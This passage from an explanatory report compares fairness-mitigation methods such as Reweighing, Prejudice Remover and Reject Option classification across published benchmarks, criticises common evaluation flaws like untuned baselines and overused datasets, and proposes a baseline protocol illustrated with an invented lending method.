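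Islam and colleagues compared 18 variants of 13 methods on Adult, COMPAS and German Credit, mostly with logistic regression. They included Reject Option Classification and a form of Reweighing that resamples the records according to their weights. They left out Prejudice Remover, which they listed among methods "empirically inferior" to the ones they tested.

On average, post-processing methods were 2% to 5% less accurate than pre-processing and in-processing methods that aimed at the same fairness measure. On the Adult dataset, methods aiming for equal selection rates, including the resampling form of Reweighing, lost much more accuracy than most methods aiming for equal error rates. The unmitigated model already had similar error rates for men and women, so the methods aiming for equal error rates had little to correct.

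Islam and colleagues also list this form of Reweighing among the methods that lose a lot of accuracy on COMPAS, which seems to conflict with the small losses in the 2018 comparison. Both results may be right, because random resampling adds noise that weighting doesn't, and the two studies used different measures of accuracy.

They paired the pre-processing and post-processing methods with five classifiers on Adult to see how much the results depended on the classifier. Pre-processing results changed noticeably with the classifier, while post-processing results hardly changed. Xiao and colleagues' figures for COMPAS fit this pattern, since Reweighing worked well with logistic regression and barely at all with a random forest.

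They then deliberately introduced errors into the COMPAS training data. In one version they swapped each person's age with their number of previous convictions, in another they distorted both values, and in a third they deleted entries for race and re-arrest and filled the gaps with standard estimates. The errors affected half of the African-American defendants and a tenth of the others.

Most pre-processing and in-processing methods lost another 5% to 10% of their accuracy. The resampling form of Reweighing lost only 2% to 4%, but it had been less accurate to start with. Post-processing was least affected by errors in age and convictions, because it doesn't use them. Errors in race and re-arrest did reduce its accuracy by 2% to 5% and its fairness by 5% to 10%. Reject Option Classification was among the methods whose fairness fell least.

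Post-processing did worse on a measure of individual treatment, the share of people whose decision would change if only their sex or race were different. Reject Option classification does worse because of its separate thresholds, and widening its critical region always worsens the result.

### A test on hospital records

Most of these studies use the same few public datasets, but *Bias Discovery in Machine Learning Models for Mental Health* (Mosteiro, Kuiper and colleagues, 2022) used 3,192 admissions to a psychiatric department in Utrecht. Its models used a patient's first 14 days in hospital to predict whether staff would give the patient benzodiazepines, which are addictive tranquillisers, during the rest of the stay. Gender should play no part in prescribing these drugs, but without bias mitigation the models predicted them more often for men.

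They tested Reweighing with two classifiers and Prejudice Remover with a penalty strength of 25, and averaged the results over five folds. All figures in the table are percentages or percentage points, and a negative gap favours women.

| | Balanced accuracy | Statistical parity difference | Average odds difference | Equal opportunity difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 83.4 | 11.0 | 4.6 | 3.8 |
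| with Reweighing | 83.0 | 6.6 | 0.3 | −0.4 |
| with Prejudice Remover | 79.3 | 6.0 | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| Random forest | 84.3 | 8.3 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| with Reweighing | 84.7 | 7.0 | 0.4 | −0.1 |

Prejudice Remover lost four points of balanced accuracy, while Reweighing lost almost none. The parity gap was 0.6 points smaller with Prejudice Remover, but this difference was much smaller than the variation between folds, which was more than 3 points.

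Reweighing almost equalised the error rates but left more than half of the parity gap, as Xi and Yu's theory predicts when the groups have different base rates. Reweighing changed much less with the random forest, though there was also less disparity to correct.

Mosteiro and colleagues didn't test post-processing because, they argued, it needs separate records for adjusting the predictions, and clinical datasets are too small to spare any. But they had already set records aside to choose each model's decision threshold, and they could have used the same records to choose a separate threshold for each gender.

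### Fairea: comparing a method with random replacement

A small disparity proves little by itself, because a classifier that gives everyone the same label has no disparity. In 2021 Hort and several colleagues used this fact to design Fairea, a test of whether a method does better than replacing some of the model's predictions at random.

*A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) explains how Fairea works. Fairea replaces a random 10% of the unmitigated model's predictions with the most common label in the data, then repeats this with 20%, 30% and so on up to 100%, recording the accuracy and disparity each time. Any sensible method should beat the line that joins these points.

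For example, the invented hiring classifier from the start of this report was right about 82% of 200 applicants and had a statistical parity difference of 0.48. The most common label is acceptance, with 60% of applicants. If Fairea replaces half of the predictions with acceptances, the expected disparity halves to 0.24 and accuracy falls to 71%, halfway between 82% and 60%. If it replaces all of them, the disparity is zero and accuracy is 60%.

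A mitigation method can then land in one of five regions.

| Disparity with the method | Accuracy with the method | Accuracy of random replacement at that disparity | Region |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 83% | not needed | Win-win: fairer and more accurate |
| 0.12 | 78% | 65.5% | Good trade-off |
| 0.36 | 75% | 76.5% | Poor trade-off |
| 0.55 | 84% | not needed | Inverted: more accurate but less fair |
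| 0.50 | 80% | not needed | Lose-lose: less fair and less accurate |

Fairea also measures the size of good trade-offs. It draws a vertical and a horizontal line from the method's point to the replacement line and measures the area enclosed by the three lines. For the method in the second row, this is a triangle 0.125 high and 0.273 wide, with an area of 0.017. A method with a smaller effect, reaching a disparity of 0.40 with 81.5% accuracy, would also have a good trade-off, but with an area of only 0.001.

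Fairea's test is often easy to pass. On the Adult dataset, Kamiran and Calders's decision tree was 86% accurate, and predicting a low income for everyone is 76% accurate. Replacing randomly chosen predictions with "low income" until the gap between men and women closes therefore loses 10 points of accuracy. Predicting a high income for randomly chosen women would close the same gap and lose a little over 4 points. A method that closed the gap but lost 8 points would have a good trade-off according to Fairea, yet do worse than this simple alternative.

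The random-replacement baseline is harder to beat when one label is very common. In the bank marketing data, 87% of people have the same label and good models are about 90% accurate, so random replacement loses only about 3 points of accuracy. Chen and colleagues found that mitigation methods had their worst trade-offs on this dataset. They attribute this to the imbalance between the labels, but the stronger baseline probably contributed too.

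Fairea doesn't work for some measures, such as the gap in error rates between men and women. The hiring classifier makes 18 mistakes about the men and 18 about the women, so the gap is zero. After full replacement, it would be wrong about 20 men and 60 women, a gap of 40 points. Random replacement widens this gap, so it can't serve as a benchmark for the measure.

### Seventeen methods on eight tasks

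Chen and colleagues tested 17 methods on eight tasks, one for each protected attribute in five datasets. Adult, COMPAS and German Credit have two protected attributes each, while the bank data and a survey of medical spending have one each. They trained seven classifiers on each task (logistic regression, a random forest, a support vector machine and four neural networks) and ran every method 50 times with each classifier. The 17 methods include three versions of Reject Option Classification, because AIF360 lets users choose which fairness measure the method should limit.

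Across all methods, mitigation significantly reduced accuracy in 66% of cases, while it significantly improved the statistical parity difference in only 59% and the equal opportunity difference in 52%. Reweighing reduced performance least often, with significant falls in 27% of cases across 11 performance measures.

The next table gives mean ranks among the 17 methods, where lower is better. The last row gives the share of comparisons in which each method had the best trade-off according to Fairea, with ties counting for every method involved.

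| | Reweighing | Prejudice Remover | Reject Option, limiting parity | Reject Option, limiting average odds | Reject Option, limiting equal opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 4 | 7 | 11 | 10 | 11 |
| Balanced accuracy | 7 | 11 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Statistical parity difference | 5 | 6 | 4 | 10 | 11 |
| Average odds difference | 5 | 8 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Equal opportunity difference | 7 | 8 | 8 | 6 | 7 |
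| Best trade-off | 13% | 18% | 17% | 23% | 19% |

Reject Option Classification ranks near the bottom half on accuracy and near the top on balanced accuracy, which Chen and colleagues call macro-recall. They attribute this to performance measures often conflicting, but a more specific reason is that AIF360's search maximises balanced accuracy.

The choice of fairness measure matters just as much. The version that limits the parity difference worsened both parity and accuracy in only 1.3% of runs, but it worsened both average odds and accuracy in 22.6%. The version that limits average odds worsened both parity and accuracy in 32% of runs.

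Reweighing had the most dependable trade-offs. Across all pairs of fairness and performance measures, 27% of its runs were win-win and another 50% had a good trade-off, the highest total of any method. Its lose-lose share was 12%, compared with 25% for all methods together. Chen and colleagues compared each run with an average, so some runs would be put in the wrong category by chance.

Yet Reweighing had the best trade-off in only 13% of comparisons, a smaller share than Prejudice Remover or any version of Reject Option classification. This is partly because Fairea measures trade-offs by area. A method that improves fairness slightly with little loss of accuracy will usually beat random replacement, but a method that makes a larger change will often enclose a bigger area.

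No method consistently came first. Fairway, which removes ambiguous training records and then tunes the model for both fairness and performance, was the most successful, coming first in 30% of comparisons. Prejudice Remover had the best trade-off in 54% of comparisons on COMPAS with race as the protected attribute, but in none on Adult with race. Reweighing came first in 43% of comparisons on the bank data, its best result, and in none on Adult with sex. The three versions of Reject Option classification did best on German Credit, where they came first in 28% to 51% of comparisons, and almost never came first on COMPAS.

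Prejudice Remover's results warrant the same caution here as in the Kaggle study. If Chen and colleagues used AIF360's version unchanged, they compared one kind of logistic regression with seven unmitigated classifiers.

### Images and a well-tuned unmitigated model

Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, asked whether specialised methods still help once the unmitigated model is properly tuned. They tuned every method on each of seven image datasets, including photographs of faces and of skin lesions. This took more than 10,000 hours on A100 graphics processors.

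Many specialised methods did not reliably beat the tuned unmitigated model. The choice of optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts the network's parameters), its learning rate and the pretrained starting weights affected both fairness and accuracy, while the network's depth and the batch size had less effect. RandAugment, which alters training images at random without using group membership, gave the most consistent improvement, raising test performance for both groups on all seven datasets.

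The benchmark includes none of the three methods by name, but it includes methods similar to two of them. Resampling, like Reweighing, changes how much different kinds of records count. GapReg and MCDP, like Prejudice Remover, add a fairness penalty to the loss. The table shows their results on CelebA, where the task is to recognise wavy hair in photographs of celebrities and the groups are men and women. A parity score of 100 means that both groups receive positive predictions at the same rate.

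| | Accuracy | Gap in accuracy between groups | Parity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned unmitigated model | 86.57 | 6.76 | 67.20 |
| RandAugment | 86.72 | 6.80 | 67.37 |
| Resampling | 86.35 | 6.98 | 67.39 |
| GapReg | 85.62 | 5.90 | 75.91 |
| MCDP | 80.26 | 7.52 | 93.11 |

Even with tuning, the penalties remained useful for improving parity. GapReg raised the parity score by nearly 9 points and lowered accuracy by one point, while MCDP raised parity by 26 points and lowered accuracy by about 6. Tan and colleagues, however, chose each method's settings to narrow the accuracy gap between groups without harming either one. The penalties did badly by that standard. GapReg lowered performance for both groups on five of the seven datasets, and MCDP did so on four.

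Resampling improved performance for both groups on two datasets and lowered it for both on two others. One of the seven datasets, Waterbirds, has pictures of birds against different backgrounds and no human groups. Many methods improved both fairness and accuracy on Waterbirds, and Tan and colleagues warn that such data may make mitigation look easier than it is.

For tabular data, Liu and colleagues' 2025 results for the neural network version of Prejudice Remover are a better guide to the penalty itself. Reweighing did less well in Saini and colleagues' 2025 tests with a random forest.

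### How the three compare

The table draws on all these studies. Its figures come from different datasets and measures, so they show only approximate sizes and can't be compared exactly across rows.

| Method | Typical fairness gain | Typical accuracy loss | Does badly when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighing | Moderate but dependable. It reduced bias in 39 of 40 Kaggle models and cut the parity gap in the hospital data from 11.0 to 6.6 points. | Usually under one point, though Islam and colleagues found larger losses with resampling. | The original gap is very large, the goal is exact parity, or the classifier responds weakly to weights, as some random forests do. |
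| Prejudice Remover | Uneven. It reduced bias in 14 of 40 Kaggle models and did about as well as Reweighing on parity in the hospital data. | About 4 points of balanced accuracy in the hospital data, and more with a stronger penalty. | One label is rare, or its logistic regression has to replace a much stronger classifier. |
| Reject Option classification | Often large. It brought gaps of more than 60 points on the *Titanic* data below 5. | From very little to 18 points on the *Titanic* data, and usually smaller in balanced accuracy than in plain accuracy. | The model has little bias to begin with, the validation set is small, or a study judges it on a measure it was not set to limit. |

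## Why these comparisons can mislead, and how to run the baselines well

The rankings in these studies depend on the researchers' choices of settings, data and classifiers as well as the methods. Some common choices make the old methods look worse than they are. Researchers promoting a new method have little reason to look for mistakes that favour their own work.

### Baselines left at their defaults

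AIF360 runs Prejudice Remover with a default penalty strength η of 1, but the smallest η in Kamishima and colleagues' table of results is 5. At 1, the penalty probably removes very little of the disparity.

Prejudice Remover is easy to beat at its default setting, where it hardly narrows the gap between men and women on Adult. At η = 5, the same 2012 method reached a gap of 0.143 with an accuracy of 84.2%. Suppose a new method cuts the gap from 0.19 to 0.14 with an accuracy of 83.5%. It would look like progress beside the default, but its gap is almost the same as Prejudice Remover's at η = 5, and its accuracy is lower.

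Reject Option Classification has a similar problem because AIF360's search accepts any gap up to 0.05 by default. A new method with a gap of 0.01 then looks fairer, although the researcher could have set the limit to 0.01 for both methods.

Some benchmarks give every method the same training settings. In *Different Horses for Different Courses*, Ganesh, Cheng and colleagues (2024) tested whether this is even-handed. They reran the seven in-processing methods from Han and colleagues' benchmark FFB, including the neural network version of Prejudice Remover, on seven tabular datasets. FFB had used a single set of training settings, and the Hilbert-Schmidt penalty had the best trade-off. Ganesh and colleagues also varied the batch size, learning rate and network architecture.

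No method was best in every setting. On Adult, Prejudice Remover did as well as or better than the Hilbert-Schmidt penalty under some settings. The Hilbert-Schmidt penalty compares pairs of records within a batch, which probably explains why it did less well on COMPAS and German Credit, where the batches were small. With large batches and a high learning rate, most of the methods that had done well in other settings failed to converge, while two adversarial methods that had been unremarkable gave good results. When Ganesh and colleagues compared only each method's best runs, several methods were competitive on almost every dataset, and all seven were competitive on German Credit.

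The best result from many runs is partly due to luck, so these results show what each method can reach, not what a user should expect from one attempt. They still undermine any ranking based on one combination of settings. Tan and colleagues make the same criticism of image research, where many earlier studies reported gains while keeping the main training settings fixed for all baselines and datasets.

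The usual reason given for not tuning is the time it takes. This is a serious concern for large image models, but much less so for Prejudice Remover on Adult. One run took two minutes in Ganesh and colleagues' tests, so fifty would take less than two hours.

### One result against many

Reweighing gives one combination of accuracy and disparity, while the other two methods and most new ones give a curve. Suppose an unmitigated model is 83% accurate with a gap of 18 points between men and women, and Reweighing is 82% accurate with a gap of 10. One of a new method's 20 settings gives 82.2% accuracy and a gap of 14. Neither Reweighing nor the new method is better on both measures, so a paper can present the new one as a useful compromise.

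If a coin toss decides, for each applicant, whether to use the unmitigated model or the reweighed one, the expected accuracy is 82.5% and the expected gap is 14 points, which beats the new method. Changing the odds of the toss gives every other point on the straight line between the two models. No lender would want to make decisions this way, but the line gives Reweighing its own curve for comparison, and a new method should lie above it.

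A method with many settings also has more chances to score well by luck. If a researcher tries 20 settings and reports the one that did best on the test data, that result is partly due to chance. She should choose the setting on separate validation data, but only 36 of the 324 experimental papers that Hort and colleagues surveyed reported a validation set.

Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, describe a related mistake that has put post-processing at a disadvantage. Researchers usually make post-processing equalise error rates exactly, while the methods they compare it with leave a small gap and keep more accuracy. Popular software packages offered only the exact version. Cruz and Hardt wrote a linear program that finds the best group thresholds for any permitted gap and released it as the Python package error-parity.

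### Unequal access to the protected attribute

Reject Option classification needs each person's group when it makes a decision, and so does the Prejudice Remover in AIF360. Reweighing and the neural network version of Prejudice Remover need it only in training, unless the researcher also includes it as a feature. A method with more information can reach a better trade-off, so comparing the two kinds can make a new method look too weak or too strong. A new method that never takes a person's sex as input may do slightly worse than Reject Option classification and still be the best choice for a lender that can't legally use sex in its decisions. If a new method does use sex and beats Reweighing, the only reason may be that the reweighed model had no sex column.

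A paper should rank methods that use the sensitive attribute at decision time separately from those that don't, because many organisations aren't free to use the attribute or don't have it. In *ABCFair*, Defrance and colleagues note that asking for sensitive information for every prediction is often infeasible. Access to the attribute is arguably part of what a method offers, so an organisation free to use it should perhaps pick the most accurate option from either group.

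### Scoring a method on something it does not aim for

Reweighing and Prejudice Remover are both designed to equalise rates of favourable predictions, but papers often judge them by gaps in error rates. According to Hort and colleagues, 45% of papers used only one fairness measure. If that measure is the equal opportunity difference, a method can equalise favourable predictions and still score badly. In Liu and colleagues' tests on Adult, for example, the neural Prejudice Remover almost closed the gap in favourable predictions between men and women but increased the equal opportunity difference.

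Defrance, Buyl and De Bie designed ABCFair to expose such mismatches. It covers ten methods, seven definitions of fairness and three ways of dividing people into groups. It measures fairness on both scores and the yes-or-no decisions based on them. Of the three baselines, it includes only Prejudice Remover, in its neural network version.

The methods ranked differently depending on whether scores or decisions were evaluated. In predicting who has public health insurance, the unmitigated network had an AUC, which measures how well scores rank people, of 81.2%, and its decisions were 78.8% accurate. Group thresholds from the error-parity package kept that accuracy when there were two groups, but their AUC was below 70% because yes-or-no decisions can't rank people who received the same answer.

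By contrast, Prejudice Remover kept an AUC of 79% to 81% while meeting limits on the gap in average scores. But for decisions about intersectional groups, such as older Black women, none of its settings met any of the three limits that Defrance and colleagues report. This fits Kamishima and colleagues' 2017 finding that the penalty equalises scores but not necessarily decisions. The tuning may also have contributed, because the largest η in ABCFair was 5 and Defrance and colleagues chose the network's size and learning rate based on the performance of the unmitigated model.

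Scoring a method on measures it doesn't target can be justified, because unequal errors harm people whatever the method was designed to do. Prejudice Remover also did reasonably well on equal opportunity in ABCFair, though it doesn't target that measure. The mistake is to report only the measure that the new method targets and the baselines don't.

### Too much evidence from Adult and COMPAS

Hort and colleagues found that 77% of the experimental papers used the Adult dataset, 51% used COMPAS and 30% used German Credit. The average paper used 2.7 datasets. Researchers used 81 real datasets in all, but 48 appeared in only one paper each.

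The creators of the Adult dataset donated it in 1996 as a general benchmark for machine learning, not for fairness research, according to *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022). *Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) traces its first use in fairness research to a 2009 paper by Calders and colleagues, evidently the one that introduced Reweighing, and counts more than 300 later fairness papers that used it.

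Their main objection is to the task of predicting who earns more than $50,000. In 1994 the median income was $26,000, and 76% of people, 88% of Black people and 89% of women earned less than $50,000. A model that predicts a low income for nearly all women is therefore usually right about them. A standard logistic regression is 85% accurate overall, but 92.7% accurate for women and 91.4% for Black people, whereas models for other tasks often do worse for disadvantaged groups.

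To find out how much the cut-off matters, Ding and colleagues rebuilt the dataset from census records that give exact incomes. They varied the cut-off from $6,000 to $70,000 and applied one pre-processing, one in-processing and one post-processing method at each value. Reaching statistical parity lowered accuracy much more with a cut-off near $25,000 than near $50,000. A fairness method can therefore appear to lose little accuracy on Adult mainly because of the $50,000 cut-off chosen in the 1990s. With high cut-offs, so few people had a favourable label that differences between the methods in equal opportunity were hard to distinguish from chance.

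Ding and colleagues offer replacements drawn from the American Community Survey, a large annual census survey. Their package, folktables, covers income, employment, health insurance, moving house and commuting, for every state and for the years 2014 to 2018. Each method's effect varied greatly in size between states, and training a model in one state and using it in another could raise or lower accuracy and fairness. A result from one national dataset in one year may therefore not hold in a particular state.

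Some of these tasks leave a mitigation method little to fix. When Cruz and Hardt used only the two largest racial groups, unmitigated models already had error-rate gaps below 10 points on four of the five tasks, and below one point on two of them.

COMPAS has deeper problems. Bao, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *It's COMPASlicated*, explain that its label records re-arrest, while courts care about new crimes. Police arrest people at different rates in different neighbourhoods, so the error in the label is related to race. Re-arrests can also be recorded only for people who were free to be arrested, and detention decisions differ by race too. The race column treats Hispanic as a race, although official US statistics classify it as an ethnicity.

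Barenstein, in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), found that ProPublica had mistakenly applied the two-year cut-off in its COMPAS file to people who weren't arrested again but not to those who were. The file therefore contains too many people who reoffended, which makes its recidivism rate too high. Any method that uses base rates, as Reweighing does, starts from these distorted numbers.

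Using COMPAS is still reasonable for a purely technical comparison. *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022) does so because it improves on a method that its inventors tested on COMPAS, and it warns that reliable labels don't exist. Bao and colleagues object to papers that treat a good result on COMPAS as evidence about real courts.

### Different classifiers underneath

A new method built on boosted trees can beat Reweighing applied to a logistic regression even if its fairness technique is worse. If the trees are two points more accurate than the logistic regression before mitigation, the new technique can lose one point more than Reweighing does and the new method will still be more accurate. Readers can't separate the effect of the classifier from that of the fairness technique when a paper tests only one classifier, as 70% of the papers in Hort and colleagues' survey did.

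Hardt and two co-authors proposed post-processing that equalises error rates, and over the next seven years hundreds of papers claimed to improve on it. Cruz and Hardt suspected that many of those improvements came from better underlying models rather than better fairness methods, and they found a way to separate the two effects.

The technique, called unprocessing, takes a model trained to be fair, ignores the fairness goal, and finds the decision threshold for each group that makes the model as accurate as possible. In the example of the ten job applicants, reweighing multiplied women's odds of acceptance by 2.25 and men's by 0.375, so an original score of 0.5 becomes 0.69 for a woman and 0.27 for a man. If the model has learned the weighted probabilities exactly, using those two scores as the thresholds for women and men restores the unmitigated model's decisions. Once every model has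 been unprocessed, researchers can compare the quality of the models' scores directly.

Cruz and Hardt used the five folktables tasks and a survey of medical spending. On the folktables tasks they compared four racial groups, and measured unfairness as the largest gap between any two groups in true positive rate or false positive rate. They combined four ordinary classifiers (boosted trees, a random forest, a neural network and logistic regression) with two pre-processing and three in-processing methods. With the unmitigated classifiers, this made 20 combinations. For each dataset they then took these steps:

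1. They put 60% of the records in a training set and divided the rest equally between validation and test sets.
2. They trained each combination 50 times with randomly chosen settings, which gave 1,000 models.
3. They unprocessed all 1,000 on the validation data and picked the model with the highest accuracy, paying no attention to fairness.
4. They found the best group thresholds for that one model at every permitted gap, in steps of one percentage point.
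5. They compared the resulting curve with all 1,000 original models on the test data.

They repeated the folktables experiments with only two groups, which brought the total to 11,000 models in 11 experiments. In every experiment, the most accurate model's curve matched or beat those of all the other models, within the margin of error. Getting the best trade-off therefore required only training the most accurate model possible and then setting a threshold for each group.

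The most accurate model always used boosted trees. In the main experiments, it was an unmitigated model on two of the five tasks and came from a fairness method on the other three. Those fairness methods had therefore found slightly better scores, perhaps because some of them use far more computing time. One in-processing method took about ten times as long to train as plain boosted trees, while finding thresholds added little time.

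The authors had interests on both sides of the comparison, since Hardt had helped invent the winning approach and Cruz had helped invent FairGBM, one of the losing methods.

Cruz and Hardt's result agrees with the theory that group thresholds are optimal when the scores are accurate, and it suggests that scores from tabular data are often accurate enough. Its scope is narrower than the paper's title implies. They tested equal error rates, not statistical parity, and didn't include any of the three baselines. They also didn't test images or text, and the margins of error were wide on the medical data, the smallest dataset. The result doesn't help an organisation that can't use race in its decisions. Theorists have also constructed cases where thresholds are not the best solution.

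Reject Option classification also sets two thresholds on a trained model, but it restricts which thresholds can be chosen. Except by chance, it can therefore at best match the thresholds that Cruz and Hardt compute for the same model.

### Newer results for and against

*Where to Intervene?*, the 2026 benchmark, tests whether post-processing still works when the training data are deliberately noisy. It uses synthetic records made with differential privacy, which adds noise to limit any one person's influence on the result. Reweighing, Reject Option classification and equalised-odds post-processing were the most reliable methods across four datasets and three classifiers. The two post-processing methods had the best trade-offs between fairness and accuracy. Reweighing improved fairness steadily, particularly statistical parity, but often lost some accuracy. These results support Cruz and Hardt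 under harder conditions, although two of the datasets are Adult and COMPAS. A third consists of newer census records from Utah, with the income cut-off at the median of about $38,000, which is less extreme than Adult's.

ABCFair raises a more basic doubt with its student dataset, which has both people's guesses and the actual outcomes. Defrance and colleagues trained models on the guesses and found that fairer models were less accurate when tested on the guesses but more accurate when tested on the actual outcomes. The methods with the best trade-offs on the guesses did worse on the actual outcomes. The dataset is small, and they used only five random splits, but if the pattern holds elsewhere, a benchmark with biased labels could rank methods in the wrong order. Cruz and Hardt's result would be vulnerable too, since they choose the model that best matches the recorded labels.

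Other researchers are working on narrower comparisons. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) focuses on group thresholds because a company can add them to any classifier it already runs, and examines them in eight evaluations from different fields. *Revisiting Pre-processing Group Fairness* (2025) introduces FairPrep, a framework built on AIF360. FairPrep runs pre-processing methods through the same steps and reports their results automatically. It could make comparisons between Reweighing and other pre-processing methods more consistent, but it leaves out group thresholds, which any of these methods would have to beat.

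### A protocol for new methods

A researcher with a new method can avoid most of these faults with a few days of computing on tabular data. She should include the following baselines.

| Baseline | What to vary | Uses the group at decision time |
|---|---|---|
| Unmitigated model | Its ordinary training settings, with and without the protected attribute as a feature | Only if it is a feature |
| Reweighing | Nothing, but draw the line to the unmitigated model | Only if it is a feature |
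| Prejudice Remover | η from 0 through 1, 5, 15 and 30 to 100, or until nearly everyone gets the same prediction | Yes in AIF360, no in most network versions |
| Reject Option classification | The permitted gap (0.01, 0.02, 0.05, 0.10), on each fairness measure in the paper | Yes |
| Group thresholds on the most accurate model | The permitted gap, in steps of 0.01 | Yes |

The η values apply to AIF360. Another program may scale the penalty differently, so its users have to find the useful range by trial. A run with η = 0 is useful because it shows how Prejudice Remover's own classifier behaves without the penalty.

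All methods should use the same records, features, random splits, underlying classifier and number of settings tried. Fifty random settings per method, as in Cruz and Hardt's study, is reasonable. AIF360's Prejudice Remover can't use another classifier, so a paper about neural networks or boosted trees should add its neural network version or unprocess the models before comparing them.

Three datasets is a sensible minimum. At least one should come from folktables, with more than one state and more than one income cut-off. Adult can be included for comparison with older papers. The unmitigated model should have a substantial fairness gap on each dataset.

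The number of splits needed depends on the smallest difference that matters. In Biswas and Rajan's experiments, the statistical parity difference had a standard deviation of about 0.03 between runs. If two methods vary that much independently, the 95% margin of error on the difference between their averages is about 0.04 with 5 splits, 0.03 with 10, 0.02 with 20 and 0.01 with 50. Running both methods on the same splits usually narrows the margin, but the splits share records, so the calculation understates it. Twenty splits is a reasonable minimum, and small datasets need more. Hort and colleagues found that, among the 143 papers that reported how many times they repeated their experiments, the most common numbers were 10 and 5.

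Averages can also hide how unstable individual models are. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) reports that single models trained on COMPAS had error rates that differed radically between groups, while the combined prediction of many models had a gap of only 2 or 3 points in false positive rates. On Adult, Ganesh and colleagues found that unmitigated models with similar accuracy disagreed on the predictions for 17% of people, compared with 34% for models trained with Prejudice Remover. A paper should report this share so that applicants can see how far their outcome depends on chance.

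Finally, the results should include each group's size, base rate, rate of favourable predictions, true positive rate and false positive rate, along with both plain and balanced accuracy. Differences between groups should be signed rather than absolute.

### The protocol applied to an invented method

Suppose a team proposes EvenTrees, a method that adds a fairness penalty to boosted trees and doesn't use an applicant's sex at decision time. The team tests it on a lender's records, half of which are for men and half for women. In these records, 50% of the men and 30% of the women repaid their loans. All figures in this example are invented.

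| | First draft: accuracy | First draft: gap | With the protocol: accuracy at a gap of 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvenTrees | 81.0% | 5 points | 81.0% |
| Reweighing | 78.0% | 11 points | Doesn't reach 5 points |
| Prejudice Remover | 79.5% | 17 points | 80.2% |
| Reject Option classification | 76.0% | 5 points | 81.3% |
| Group thresholds | Not tested | Not tested | 81.5% |

In the first draft, the team ran the baselines on a logistic regression and left Prejudice Remover at η = 1, and EvenTrees beat them all. Under the protocol, Reweighing and the two threshold methods use the same boosted trees as EvenTrees, and Prejudice Remover uses a tuned neural network. Group thresholds are then half a point more accurate than EvenTrees. With 20 splits and a standard deviation of one point, the margin of error is about 0.6 points, so the two methods are tied, but group thresholds need no special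 training.

EvenTrees does better among the methods that don't use sex at decision time. It beats Prejudice Remover by 0.8 points, slightly more than the margin. Reweighing can't reach a gap of 5 points, so the team also compares it with EvenTrees at 10 points, where both are 82% accurate. If the result also holds on other datasets, the team can recommend EvenTrees to a lender that needs a small gap and can't use sex in its decisions.

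The rates for each group add something that the gap conceals.

| | Unmitigated: men | Unmitigated: women | EvenTrees: men | EvenTrees: women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable predictions | 49.0% | 31.0% | 44.0% | 39.0% |
| True positive rate | 82.0% | 73.3% | 75.0% | 83.3% |
| False positive rate | 16.0% | 12.9% | 13.0% | 20.0% |

The equal opportunity difference goes from 8.7 points in favour of men to 8.3 points in favour of women. A paper that reported only its absolute value would suggest almost nothing had changed. For every 1,000 applicants of each sex, EvenTrees rejects 35 more men who would have repaid and 30 fewer women who would have repaid, and it lends to 50 more women who will default.
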